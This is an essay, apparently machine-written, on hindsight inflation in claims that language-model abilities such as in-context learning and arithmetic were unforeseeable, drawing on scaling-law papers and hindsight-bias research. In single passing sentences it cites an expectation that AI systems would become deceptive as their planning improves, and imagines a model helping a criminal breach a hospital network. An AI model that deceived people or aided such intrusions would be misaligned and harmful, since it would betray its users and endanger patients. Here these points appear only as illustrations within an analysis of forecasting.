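# Hindsight inflation in claims that AI capabilities were unforeseeable

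## The claim and four things it can mean

Hindsight inflation means overstating, after an event, how hard it was to foresee. Researchers, official bodies and AI developers often write that an ability appeared without warning in language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Sometimes that is true. In other cases somebody had published a forecast that few people read, or older models already had the ability and nobody had found how to bring it out. Some writers also use "unpredictable" in a much narrower sense than most readers will assume. The meaning of the claim has to be clear before anyone can test it, and it matters for policy because a government that believes no one can foresee the next ability will plan differently from one that believes no one tried.

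### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

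Training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If the model gives the true next word a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Researchers average the loss over many words.

The loss falls very regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. For models with ample data and training, it is $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant that comes from the fit. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same exponent for Kaplan's law. According to *What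 Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss should follow a power law, so anyone who extrapolates the curve is assuming that the observed pattern will continue.

The formula predicts that loss will fall by about 30 per cent when model size increases 117-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. No one can tell from that figure whether the larger model will be able to add. To test for specific abilities like this, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K consists of maths word problems. MMLU has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing earns 25 per cent.

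A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, for instance "Translate into French: cheese". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compares two ways to get a model to do such a task. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a dataset of English sentences with their French translations, typically thousands of pairs or more, which changes the model's weights. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user writes an instruction, a few translated pairs, or both, followed by the new English word. The model then continues the text, and the most likely continuation is the French word. A prompt with a few worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or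 recognises one it had seen in training.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model replied 27, which is wrong, when the worked example in its prompt gave only an answer. With the steps included in the example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

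### The claim in use

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford report, describes GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a prompt alone as an emergent property that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

That sentence contains two statements that need different evidence. Whether OpenAI trained GPT-3 specifically for in-context learning depends on how the company built the model, while whether anyone anticipated the result depends on what people thought, or at least wrote down. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since people may expect a capability that a model wasn't specifically trained to have. The passive "anticipated" also leaves out who failed to anticipate the result, though Brown and colleagues had already called strong gains in in-context learning with scale "plausible".

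Governments have a version of the claim too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that "specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily". Its example is the addition of large numbers, at which models became sharply better once users prompted them to work step by step, a change in the prompt rather than in the size of the model. The surrounding text is more guarded, conceding that researchers disagree on how unpredictable such leaps are and cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will help. Earlier in the same chapter, the report says that researchers cannot reliably predict *when* specific capabilities will emerge, which is a much weaker claim because one can be sure that a capability is coming without knowing the date.

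The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used yet another word, stating that new capabilities "may emerge unexpectedly". An event is unexpected if people did not expect it, but unpredictable only if they could not have predicted it had they tried. Readers overlook this difference, and many writers probably do too.

### Four senses

Four claims hide in this vocabulary. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and each fails for its own reasons.

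| Sense | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted | No one is on record as having forecast the event. | One dated forecast of it |
| Improbable on record | People who considered the event beforehand gave it a low probability. | Dated estimates that turn out to be high, or proof that no one had considered the event |
| Unpredictable | No method available at the time would have yielded the forecast. | A method of that time that yields the forecast from data of that time |
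| Unforeseeable | No competent person using the evidence accessible at the time could reasonably have expected the event. | A sound argument from that evidence, even if nobody made it |

Whether an event is predictable can depend on how it is described. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and draws one of them. No method can predict that Mrs Jones of Leeds will win, but it is certain that someone will. A reporter can reasonably marvel at her million-to-one luck, but it would be a mistake to marvel that anyone won at all.

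Chess gives the reverse case. Suppose White can force mate in five moves from a position that no one has ever analysed. The mate is unpredicted because nobody has looked for it, but a patient player with a board will find it, and a cheap computer will find it almost instantly. The usual evidence that a language model's ability was a surprise is that the literature contains no forecast of it. That alone supports only the claim that nobody predicted the ability. Even this claim is hard to prove, because a search that finds no forecast shows only that a forecast was not easy to find.

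A surgeon who warns a patient in writing of a 2 per cent risk of nerve damage has foreseen an improbable event. If the damage occurs, nobody would call it unforeseeable. A single case wouldn't prove the estimate wrong either, since about one such operation in fifty should end that way. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar example in AI, a pilot study that asked people how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. If this happens, it will be an event that informed people had considered but thought unlikely.

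A competent person can often expect an event in general terms even when no method can forecast it precisely. A plumber who inspects a badly corroded pipe cannot tell which day it will burst, but a competent plumber would expect it to burst. An owner who ignored the plumber's advice could not call the burst unforeseeable.

An event can also be unforeseeable even though someone forecast it. Suppose a man dreams of a lottery number, tells his friends, buys the ticket and wins. His forecast refutes the claim that nobody predicted the win, but it doesn't show that a reasonable person could have expected it, because he had no good reason to believe it. With enough people guessing about AI, some guesses will come true by luck, so a researcher who finds an old forecast still has to ask what it was based on.

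Of the four meanings, "unpredictable" most needs a date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody can predict such abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". The word "simply" limits the claim to one method, plotting the scores of small models and extending the line. That method fails if the small models all score at the level of guessing, because the line is flat, but another method might work.

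*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a candidate method for predicting when an ability will emerge. The method fine-tunes small models that still perform at chance on a task, fits what the paper calls an emergence law to the results, and uses that law to estimate the point at which larger models will begin to succeed with a few-shot prompt. The researchers tested it on four benchmarks, using open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. No 3-billion model had risen above chance on any benchmark, while the 7- and 13-billion models had done so by the end of training. The paper reports that its law could accurately predict the point of emergence. This is weaker evidence than a forecast of something new, because the abilities had already appeared and the models were far smaller than GPT-3. Still, it shows that what was unpredictable in 2022 was not necessarily unpredictable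 in 2024. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise cites work that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable".

"Unforeseeable" is the strongest of the four, and it is the one that excuses people. If a method existed and the evidence it needed was public, a competent person could have predicted the event, so it was foreseeable whether or not anyone did. Foreseeability also depends on who has the evidence. If a company holds unpublished test results, an outcome can be foreseeable to some of its employees but to nobody outside the company.

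### Five blanks

Anyone who says that an ability could not have been foreseen owes the reader answers to five questions:

1. What was unforeseen, and how specifically?
2. For what date, or for what scale of model?
3. By whom?
4. From what evidence?
5. With what confidence?

Most disputes depend on how specific the forecast is, meaning how much it commits to. The least specific forecasts predict only general improvement. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that they expected larger language models to perform better than current ones, which is a real forecast, though it doesn't specify at which tasks. A more specific forecast names an ability, as when Brown and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in particular might improve strongly with scale. A still more specific one adds a scale, a score or a date. Bengio and colleagues report a study by the Forecasting Research Institute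 in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI models would reach 55 per cent accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Much of the value of such a forecast is that it can turn out to be plainly wrong.

Successful prediction at one level is little evidence that prediction will succeed at the next. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the loss to seasonal averages, which can be forecast far ahead, and single abilities to the daily weather, which cannot. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by models in the GPT-3 series. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion model got 80 per cent, while the loss fell smoothly over the same range.

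Those figures also show why the claim should include a date and a scale. A forecast in 2019 that a 175-billion-parameter model would do arithmetic in 2020 would have helped someone who had to prepare for GPT-3, while a forecast that language models would do arithmetic one day would not. Likewise, someone who expected models to add eventually could still have been astonished that a 175-billion-parameter model could add when a 13-billion-parameter model hardly could.

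When writers claim that a capability was unforeseen, the detail they most often omit is who failed to foresee it. They might mean the people who trained the model, specialists elsewhere, the whole research field, or the officials who read the field's reports, and a result that shocks one of these groups can already be familiar to another. Bommasani and colleagues write that in-context learning was not anticipated, which readers naturally take to mean that nobody anticipated it. They don't say that, and their sentence would be true in some sense if they meant only themselves.

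Outsiders did not have the smaller models' low addition scores when they might have tried to predict the jump. Brown and colleagues trained the smaller models as a comparison for the largest one and published the whole series together, so the public saw the flat part of the curve and its sudden rise in the same paper. Before that, an outsider would have had to forecast from the published scaling law, older models or their own tests. Whether they could have predicted the models' arithmetic ability that way is a separate question from whether the curve looks abrupt once plotted.

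Expressions of confidence such as "plausible", "likely" and "90 per cent" are not interchangeable, and neither are "we did not expect it" and "we thought it impossible". Someone who gave an outcome a one-in-three chance did not expect it, but has no grounds to call it unforeseeable when it happens. Vague words do most harm afterwards, because "plausible" can be read as foresight if the ability appears and as mere caution if it does not.

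With the blanks filled in, the claim might be that early in 2020, specialists outside OpenAI who knew the published scaling law and had tested the older models would have given less than a 5% chance that a model with 175 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. Unlike "nobody saw it coming", this claim is specific enough that a historian could look for evidence for or against it.

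### Inflation and its opposite

Hindsight bias is the reverse of hindsight inflation. It means overstating, after an event, how foreseeable it was or how far one had foreseen it oneself. Both errors can start from the same true facts, and both usually depend on how one describes the event. Adding detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. Almost certainly nobody had forecast that GPT-3 would score 80 per cent on three-digit sums at 175 billion parameters, but almost nothing is forecast in such detail. Kaplan and colleagues had already predicted in print, however, that a larger model would perform better. A writer inflates the surprise by moving from the detailed description to "no one could have imagined anything like this", and falls into hindsight bias by moving from the loose one to "it was obvious all along".

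The two sides of a debate can therefore seem to contradict each other when they are describing events at different levels of detail, and each has real evidence. Ganguli and colleagues are unusual in making both claims together. They argue that a large model's loss is predictable, which makes it a safer investment, but its specific abilities are not, which makes the consequences of releasing it hard to anticipate. They call this combination paradoxical and explain that any one task is a tiny part of a model's output, so performance on it can change abruptly while overall performance changes smoothly. Either claim alone is an oversimplification that could serve a company's interests, the first when it is raising money for its next model and the second when it has to explain what its last one did.

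A reply to the Stanford report shows how close the two attitudes can be. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) agreed that emergence was one of the subject's two great themes. But he concluded, as the report had not, that if new behaviours keep appearing, people should expect them and start preparing. The future, he wrote, is uncertain but "not unknowable". He named abilities that he expected, among them deceptive behaviour as systems became better at strategic planning, but gave no date or probability. His forecasts therefore leave two of the five blanks empty, though they still offer a good deal more than the report did.

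In October 2021, Steinhardt wrote that a 2018 OpenAI paper had provided "the first hint" of few-shot abilities. By then everyone in the field knew what GPT-3 could do, and a result is far easier to recognise as a hint when one knows what it hinted at. He may well have been right about the paper. To show that the hint could have been recognised before GPT-3, one would need a text from 2018 or 2019 that drew the conclusion, or an argument from the evidence of those years that a competent reader would have accepted then.

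## Hindsight bias and its reverse

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people struggle to judge the past without using what they learned later. Most of their experiments show hindsight bias. A smaller and more disputed group shows its reverse, which is hindsight inflation in a single person.

### The standard effect

The classic experiments come from Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 article. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event that they were unlikely to know. One passage described the campaign that the British in India began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others found an extra sentence at the end that gave one of four possible outcomes as fact, and for three of the four groups that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, in the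 light of the passage. These are the mean estimates from groups of 20 students:

| Outcome | Students who did not know the result | Students who believed that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who thought an outcome had happened judged it more likely, even when it was one of the three that had not. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. All 24 showed this effect, which averaged 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff named the tendency "creeping determinism", though only 2.1 per cent of the students who had read a result called it certain.

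The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who did not know the outcome. Of the experiment's results, this one is the most relevant to old AI papers, such as the 2018 paper in which Steinhardt saw a first hint of few-shot abilities. If GPT-3 had been a disappointment, he might well have overlooked that hint.

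Some of the shift in probability may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the conditions that produced it. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. After two red draws and two blue ones, a sensible person gives blue a 50 per cent chance on the next draw. If the ball is blue, that person should conclude that blue had been somewhat likelier than it seemed, but would be wrong to believe they would have said so before the draw.

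Fischhoff tested for that mistake. He gave 80 students the passages with their supposed outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of uninformed students, a gap almost as large as when students were not asked to ignore the outcome. In a further experiment, students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been told the supposed outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. A critic who says what OpenAI's staff must have expected in 2019 is likewise guessing the views of people who did not know the outcome.

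These experiments compare different groups of people. Showing that one person misremembers an estimate requires a record of what that person originally said. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall or reconstruct their estimates. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after the longer delays.

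For events that the students believed had not happened, only 57 per cent generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, a result that chance could explain. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may be less affected by a report that something did not happen. If so, AI offers many opportunities for the bias, because new abilities are announced in papers and press releases, while the absence of an expected ability usually goes unreported.

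The students also misremembered their forecasts in a way that removed most of the surprises. They reported that 10 per cent of the events to which they had originally given no chance had happened. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30 per cent had happened. Students who had made no estimates beforehand, and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed much the same bias, so writing a forecast down gives little protection unless someone later rereads it.

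The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which retells the Nixon study for intelligence analysts, remarks that analysts rarely seem very surprised by events, or rarely let themselves seem so. The second possibility concerns reputation rather than memory, and an outsider who hears only the remark cannot tell which explanation is right. In three experiments with a total of 500 participants, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues found that people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes and did not notice this through introspection.

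Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully replicated, with 890 people, the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues, whose attempt failed, concluded in 2025 that the original had low replicability. Hindsight bias in general has much broader support. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on it, covering elections, medical diagnoses, audits and sport. The direction of the effect therefore deserves more trust than the sizes in the table above.

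### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), which researchers measure by comparing a recollection with the original record. The middle level is inevitability ("It had to happen"), which is a belief about the world. The highest is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), which is a belief about one's own abilities.

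An engineer who says that few-shot learning was bound to come once models were large enough is claiming that it was inevitable, and may still admit to having been astonished at the time. Settling that claim requires arguing about the evidence, since no old email can refute it. A colleague who says "I told everyone in 2019" is making a claim about memory, which an old email could quickly settle. Someone who says "I knew" without having told anyone is making the claim that is hardest to check, which is probably why it is the most comfortable to make.

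The levels also seem to have different causes. A good causal story mainly strengthens the sense of inevitability, while ease of thought and self-esteem mainly affect foreseeability. Roese and Vohs base this on experiments by Nestler and colleagues, and admit that the evidence for separate levels is still sparse. People asked for two explanations of an outcome show more hindsight bias than people asked for ten, apparently because those asked for ten find the task hard and take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was less certain. With GPT-3, it is very easy to produce one explanation, that the model was bigger.

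### When people exaggerate their surprise

Suppose a researcher gave an ability a 30 per cent chance of appearing, and it then appeared. If she later remembers having said 50 per cent, she shows hindsight bias. If she remembers having said 10 per cent, she shows what psychologists call reversed hindsight bias, and only this second error exaggerates how unexpected the ability was to her.

Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported a reversal of hindsight bias in three experiments, each in a different setting. People who had experienced a surprising outcome recalled their earlier judgments with the opposite of the usual bias. They took this to show that the "I knew it all along" effect has limits.

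Mark and Mellor (1994), in *We don't expect it happened*, rejected that interpretation for three reasons. First, participants had rated the quality of a product, whereas research on hindsight bias concerns how likely an event seemed. Second, a contrast effect could explain the results, especially in two of the experiments. Someone who has just encountered an excellent product may rate an ordinary one lower, just as lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Third, participants might have wanted to show that one product was superior, partly by giving similar products lower ratings.

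The objection about quality ratings matters for AI because much of the testimony about surprise consists of such ratings. "Far better than I expected" is a judgment of quality and includes no probability to compare with an earlier one. The person saying it may have just seen GPT-3 write a good paragraph and now think less of GPT-2.

Mazursky and Ofir (1996), in *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?*, replied that they had examined these alternatives and could rule them out. They accepted that ordinary hindsight bias is robust and asked only that theories of it allow for the reversal. Ofir and Mazursky (1997), in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, reported three more experiments that separated outcomes by how surprising they were. The usual bias appeared when surprise was low or moderate, and it reversed when surprise was high. They proposed that people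 normally absorb an outcome into what they already know without effort or notice. Strong surprise makes them notice that the outcome differs greatly from what they knew, so they start looking for reasons instead.

Fischhoff's data seem to conflict with the claimed reversal, since the less likely an outcome had appeared, the more a report of it raised the probability students assigned to it. The two findings may be compatible, because an outcome can be improbable without astonishing anyone. A student who reads in one sentence that a forgotten campaign ended in a peace settlement probably feels little surprise. Still, the same two researchers both claimed the reversal and refined it, so support from others counts for more than further argument between them and Mark and Mellor.

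### A search for an explanation

Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, offered a model that could yield both results. It works in four steps:

1. An outcome contradicts what a person expected, which causes initial surprise.
2. The surprise prompts a search for an explanation. An expected outcome prompts little search, and so little hindsight bias.
3. If the person finds an explanation, the outcome comes to make sense and the hindsight bias grows.
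4. If the person finds none, a feeling of surprise remains, which Pezzo calls resultant surprise. The bias then shrinks or reverses.

He reports that four experiments supported the model. According to it, hindsight bias depends on whether any surprise remains after the person has tried to explain the event, not on how large the initial surprise was.

Ganguli and colleagues described a jump in three-digit addition between the two largest models in the GPT-3 series. A researcher who decides that large models simply learn more will come to find the result predictable. Another, who can't see why the ability should appear between those two sizes, will stay surprised and may later recall having thought it impossible. Under this model of hindsight bias, an explanation can make the result seem predictable even if it is wrong. The scaling law can give a comforting sense that someone had worked out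 the jump beforehand, even though the law predicts only the loss.

This would mean that the same person's story can change. Soon after a surprising result, before anyone can explain it well, people would tend to say that no one could have known. Once an explanation has spread through the field, more of them would say that the result was obvious, even though there is no new evidence about what anyone believed beforehand. An interview from the week of a model's release and one from three years later are therefore different kinds of testimony, even from the same engineer.

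When people can't remember a prediction, they may also use their surprise to estimate how far it was from the outcome, as Müller and Stahlberg (2007) proposed. Someone who remembers being stunned by GPT-3, but not what she had expected, may infer that she had thought it nearly impossible, when she had never considered the question. *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* describes two other effects. Surprise prompts a deliberate attempt to make sense of the event, as in Pezzo's model, and it also biases that attempt, because memories that fit the surprise come to mind more easily. A surprised researcher might recall the sceptical talk she heard in 2019 and forget the colleague who was optimistic.

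### Blame and credit

People also have reasons to prefer one story to the other. Markman and Tetlock (2000) studied people who had to account for a stock investment whose outcome depended on circumstances they could not have foreseen. *I Couldn't Have Known* reports that these accountable investors were particularly likely to make excuses of the kind in its title, deny responsibility and play down their control over the decision. The excuse was true in this experiment, but people who have to account for a decision would presumably find it just as useful when it was false.

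*I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003) examined bad outcomes that concern the person looking back. Roese and Vohs cite it among several studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones. Other studies found the reverse. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

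Roese and Vohs suggest that control explains the difference. People who had control over something that failed, such as a project at work, protect themselves by saying they could never have seen the failure coming. Bystanders, such as voters and sports fans, can't be blamed for a defeat and gain a little credit by saying they knew it would happen. Pezzo's results fit this explanation, since they suggest people may turn defensive only if they feel responsible.

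The effect of motive may not be large. Renner (2003) lists studies that found it and others that did not, and notes that researchers commonly describe it as at most "non-negligible but small", a phrase from an earlier review. She adds that the research had shortcomings. A person who stands to lose a job or a lawsuit may have stronger motives than a participant in an experiment, but that is a guess, because these studies did not test such people.

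### Hindsight in print

Editors and references may correct failings of memory in reports and papers, though the evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study that found the bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in those about other kinds of events, including elections. Meuer and colleagues (2022) examined what lets the bias into written work and found more of it when there was a greater need to explain an event and when writers had more causal information to use. They found no support for the idea that rules about content made a difference.

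Both conditions hold for GPT-3. Its abilities called for an explanation, and the literature on scaling contains plenty of material for a causal one. A history of the model can quote a real paper from 2018, date it correctly, and still make the outcome look more foreseeable than it was by leaving out papers from that year that suggested a different outcome. This may bias readers too, since Meuer and colleagues note that biased accounts can produce or increase hindsight bias in those who read them.

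### Who should say what about AI

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because the people in the experiments judged wars, state visits, products and investments, and most had far less at stake than a company that has just released a model. But expertise is not a safe reason to exempt AI researchers. Roese and Vohs describe an early meta-analysis in which experts showed less hindsight bias, and a later one, with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, that found no relation between expertise and the bias.

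If control matters as Roese and Vohs suppose, the people responsible for a system that has done harm should be the readiest to say "no one could have known". If a model helped a criminal break into a hospital's network, the managers who approved its release would have every reason to call the ability unforeseeable, while outside critics who had warned in general terms about misuse would be inclined to remember a warning about hospitals. People judging the managers afterwards would face the same difficulty as Fischhoff's students, and Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment on legal liability suggests that this difficulty affects verdicts too.

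Good news should reverse the managers' position. A laboratory whose expensive model succeeds benefits from having planned the success, and so do people who had argued for large models. We would expect people to claim they foresaw an outcome when it is welcome and easy to explain, and the essayist Gwern Branwen remarked on researchers who claimed to have predicted GPT-3.

The wish to avoid blame does not explain every claim of surprise. Bommasani and colleagues, who called in-context learning unanticipated, were academics who had not built GPT-3 and had no failure to excuse. They may have lacked a satisfying explanation for the ability, in which case Pezzo's model would apply. Scientists also have an incentive to claim surprise that the investors in Markman and Tetlock's experiment did not, because a discovery that seemed impossible gets more attention than one that everybody expected. The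 claim about in-context learning may also be true, so a motive for making it is only a reason to check it against the record.

The Nixon study's design would work for AI with little change. Before a model's release, researchers would give probabilities for 15 possible results, such as a particular score on a particular benchmark, and some months later they would try to recall those probabilities. Remembering them as closer to the actual results than they were would show hindsight bias, and remembering them as further away would show its reverse. Asking the researchers on both occasions whether they had trained the model or only watched would test the effect of responsibility.

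A historian who has only documents can try to reduce hindsight bias by giving reasons why other outcomes might have happened. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians who were told the correct diagnosis of a case showed less hindsight bias if they also had to give a reason for each rival diagnosis, though some bias remained. For GPT-3, the historian would use only evidence available in 2019 to write down why a much larger model might have gained almost nothing in few-shot ability. Two or three reasons are enough, because a historian who struggles to think of ten may take that difficulty as proof that success was certain.

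## In-context learning: what had been written before GPT-3

The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quoted the claim by Bommasani and colleagues that in-context learning was not anticipated. He went further, writing that GPT-3's ability to program and to generate legal documents had caught its creators by surprise. Bommasani and colleagues had not specified who was surprised.

A later, more careful chapter of the Stanford report still calls the control of GPT-3 through prompts emergent, but adds that "the barest glimpses" of it were evident in GPT-2. If so, someone could have published a conclusion based on those glimpses before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020.

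### Which texts count

Only a text published before a result counts as a forecast of it, so the GPT-3 paper itself does not qualify. Brown and colleagues write that they trained the model to test the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale. They may well have believed this beforehand, but they published the hypothesis together with the results.

The rule also excludes *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern Branwen dated 28 May 2020, because it is about GPT-3 from its first paragraph. The current version links to work from 2022 and later, so the date doesn't show when Gwern wrote any particular sentence. The essay is good evidence of how a close observer reacted to GPT-3, but not of what he had expected.

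### Learning with frozen weights

In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues showed how a network can learn from its input, such as a prompt, while its weights stay fixed. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many different mathematical functions, showing it examples of each function one at a time. Then they froze the weights and gave it a function it had not seen. Its predictions improved as the examples came in, because it was now learning through its memory instead of its weights. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

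In 2016, two groups, one led by Duan and the other by Wang, trained recurrent networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They used families of related tasks, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A trained network could then try out a new set of machines and settle on a good one without any change to its weights.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind this work, as saying that meta-learning is "something that just happens" when a system with a memory trains on a series of related tasks. According to the essay, the researchers had been surprised to discover it. They seem to have come to see it as inevitable once they had an explanation, as Pezzo's model of hindsight bias would predict. Because the essay gives no date for the remark, it can't count as a forecast, but the 2016 experiments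 are still usable as evidence.

These papers established that a network with fixed weights can learn from examples in its input if it was trained on many tasks. They did not concern large language models. To anticipate GPT-3's in-context learning from them, a reader also had to assume that training on ordinary web text amounts to training on many tasks. Brown and colleagues rely on that assumption when they name the 2001 work as related to their own, explaining that the broad range of tasks is implicit in their model's training text.

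### GPT-2 and the missing premise

In 2018, Bryan McCann and colleagues took ten language tasks, including translation and summarisation, and posed each as a question about a passage. One model learned all ten. The instruction was now part of the model's input, so the model no longer needed a separate component for each task. But McCann and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of every task, and their results gave little reason to think that predicting the next word would be enough to learn them.

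Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI took that further step in the GPT-2 paper of February 2019, fifteen months before GPT-3. They speculated that a language model with sufficient capacity would begin to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in text, because doing so would help it predict the text. People on the web often perform tasks in passing, for instance by quoting a French sentence and then translating it into English. A model predicts the English better if it can identify the task and translate the sentence.

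Radford and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 without any further training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they gave it several English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence. They called both uses zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training examples of the task, but people now call the translation prompt few-shot. Brown and colleagues mention this confusion in a footnote. They also credit the GPT-2 paper with an earlier attempt at the method they named in-context learning in 2020.

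In-context learning worked badly in GPT-2. The model correctly answered only 4 per cent of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through a conversation, it scored 55 out of 100, and by 2020 that was more than 35 points behind the best system. It could translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had tried to filter out other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in its training text.

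The evidence in the paper favours reading the speculation as a forecast about later models, though a historian could still call it a comment on GPT-2. The condition was "sufficient capacity", which suggests larger models, and the abstract reported that performance on these tests had improved log-linearly with model size, meaning by a roughly constant amount each time the size grew by a given factor. The conclusion also generalised to high-capacity models, which it said "begin to learn how to perform a surprising number of tasks" without explicit supervision.

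This forecast names an ability but gives no size, date or score, and the word "speculation" suggests modest confidence. But it answers the doubt about Steinhardt's claim that a 2018 paper had contained a first hint of few-shot abilities, because someone had drawn the conclusion in print by early 2019. Five of the six people who wrote the GPT-2 paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the creators can hardly have been surprised that in-context learning existed, though how well it worked may have surprised them.

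Later accounts can leave out this history. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) calls in-context learning a new paradigm and contrasts GPT-3 with GPT-1 and GPT-2, which it describes as relying on supervised learning for their tasks. It omits GPT-2's weak zero-shot results. That omission makes GPT-3's ability seem to have no precedent, even though there was no obvious motive to exaggerate the surprise.

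### What the smooth curves promised

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power law as the amount of training data increased. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law of January 2020 had the same form. Both papers made it reasonable to expect that a much larger language model, given enough data and computation, would predict text better.

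Brown and colleagues confirmed that forecast, finding that the power law relating loss to computation held over another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. But the forecast was not at all specific about in-context learning, because neither Hestness nor Kaplan had measured what a model gained from examples in its prompt.

In early 2020, an outside reader already had the data needed to connect the two lines of work. Kaplan's law implied that larger models would have lower loss, and the GPT-2 paper had reported that larger models did better at tasks they had not been trained on. Brown and colleagues make roughly this argument in the GPT-3 paper. They note that loss correlates with performance on many tasks, and that in-context learning might also improve strongly with scale because it depends on the skills stored in a model's parameters.

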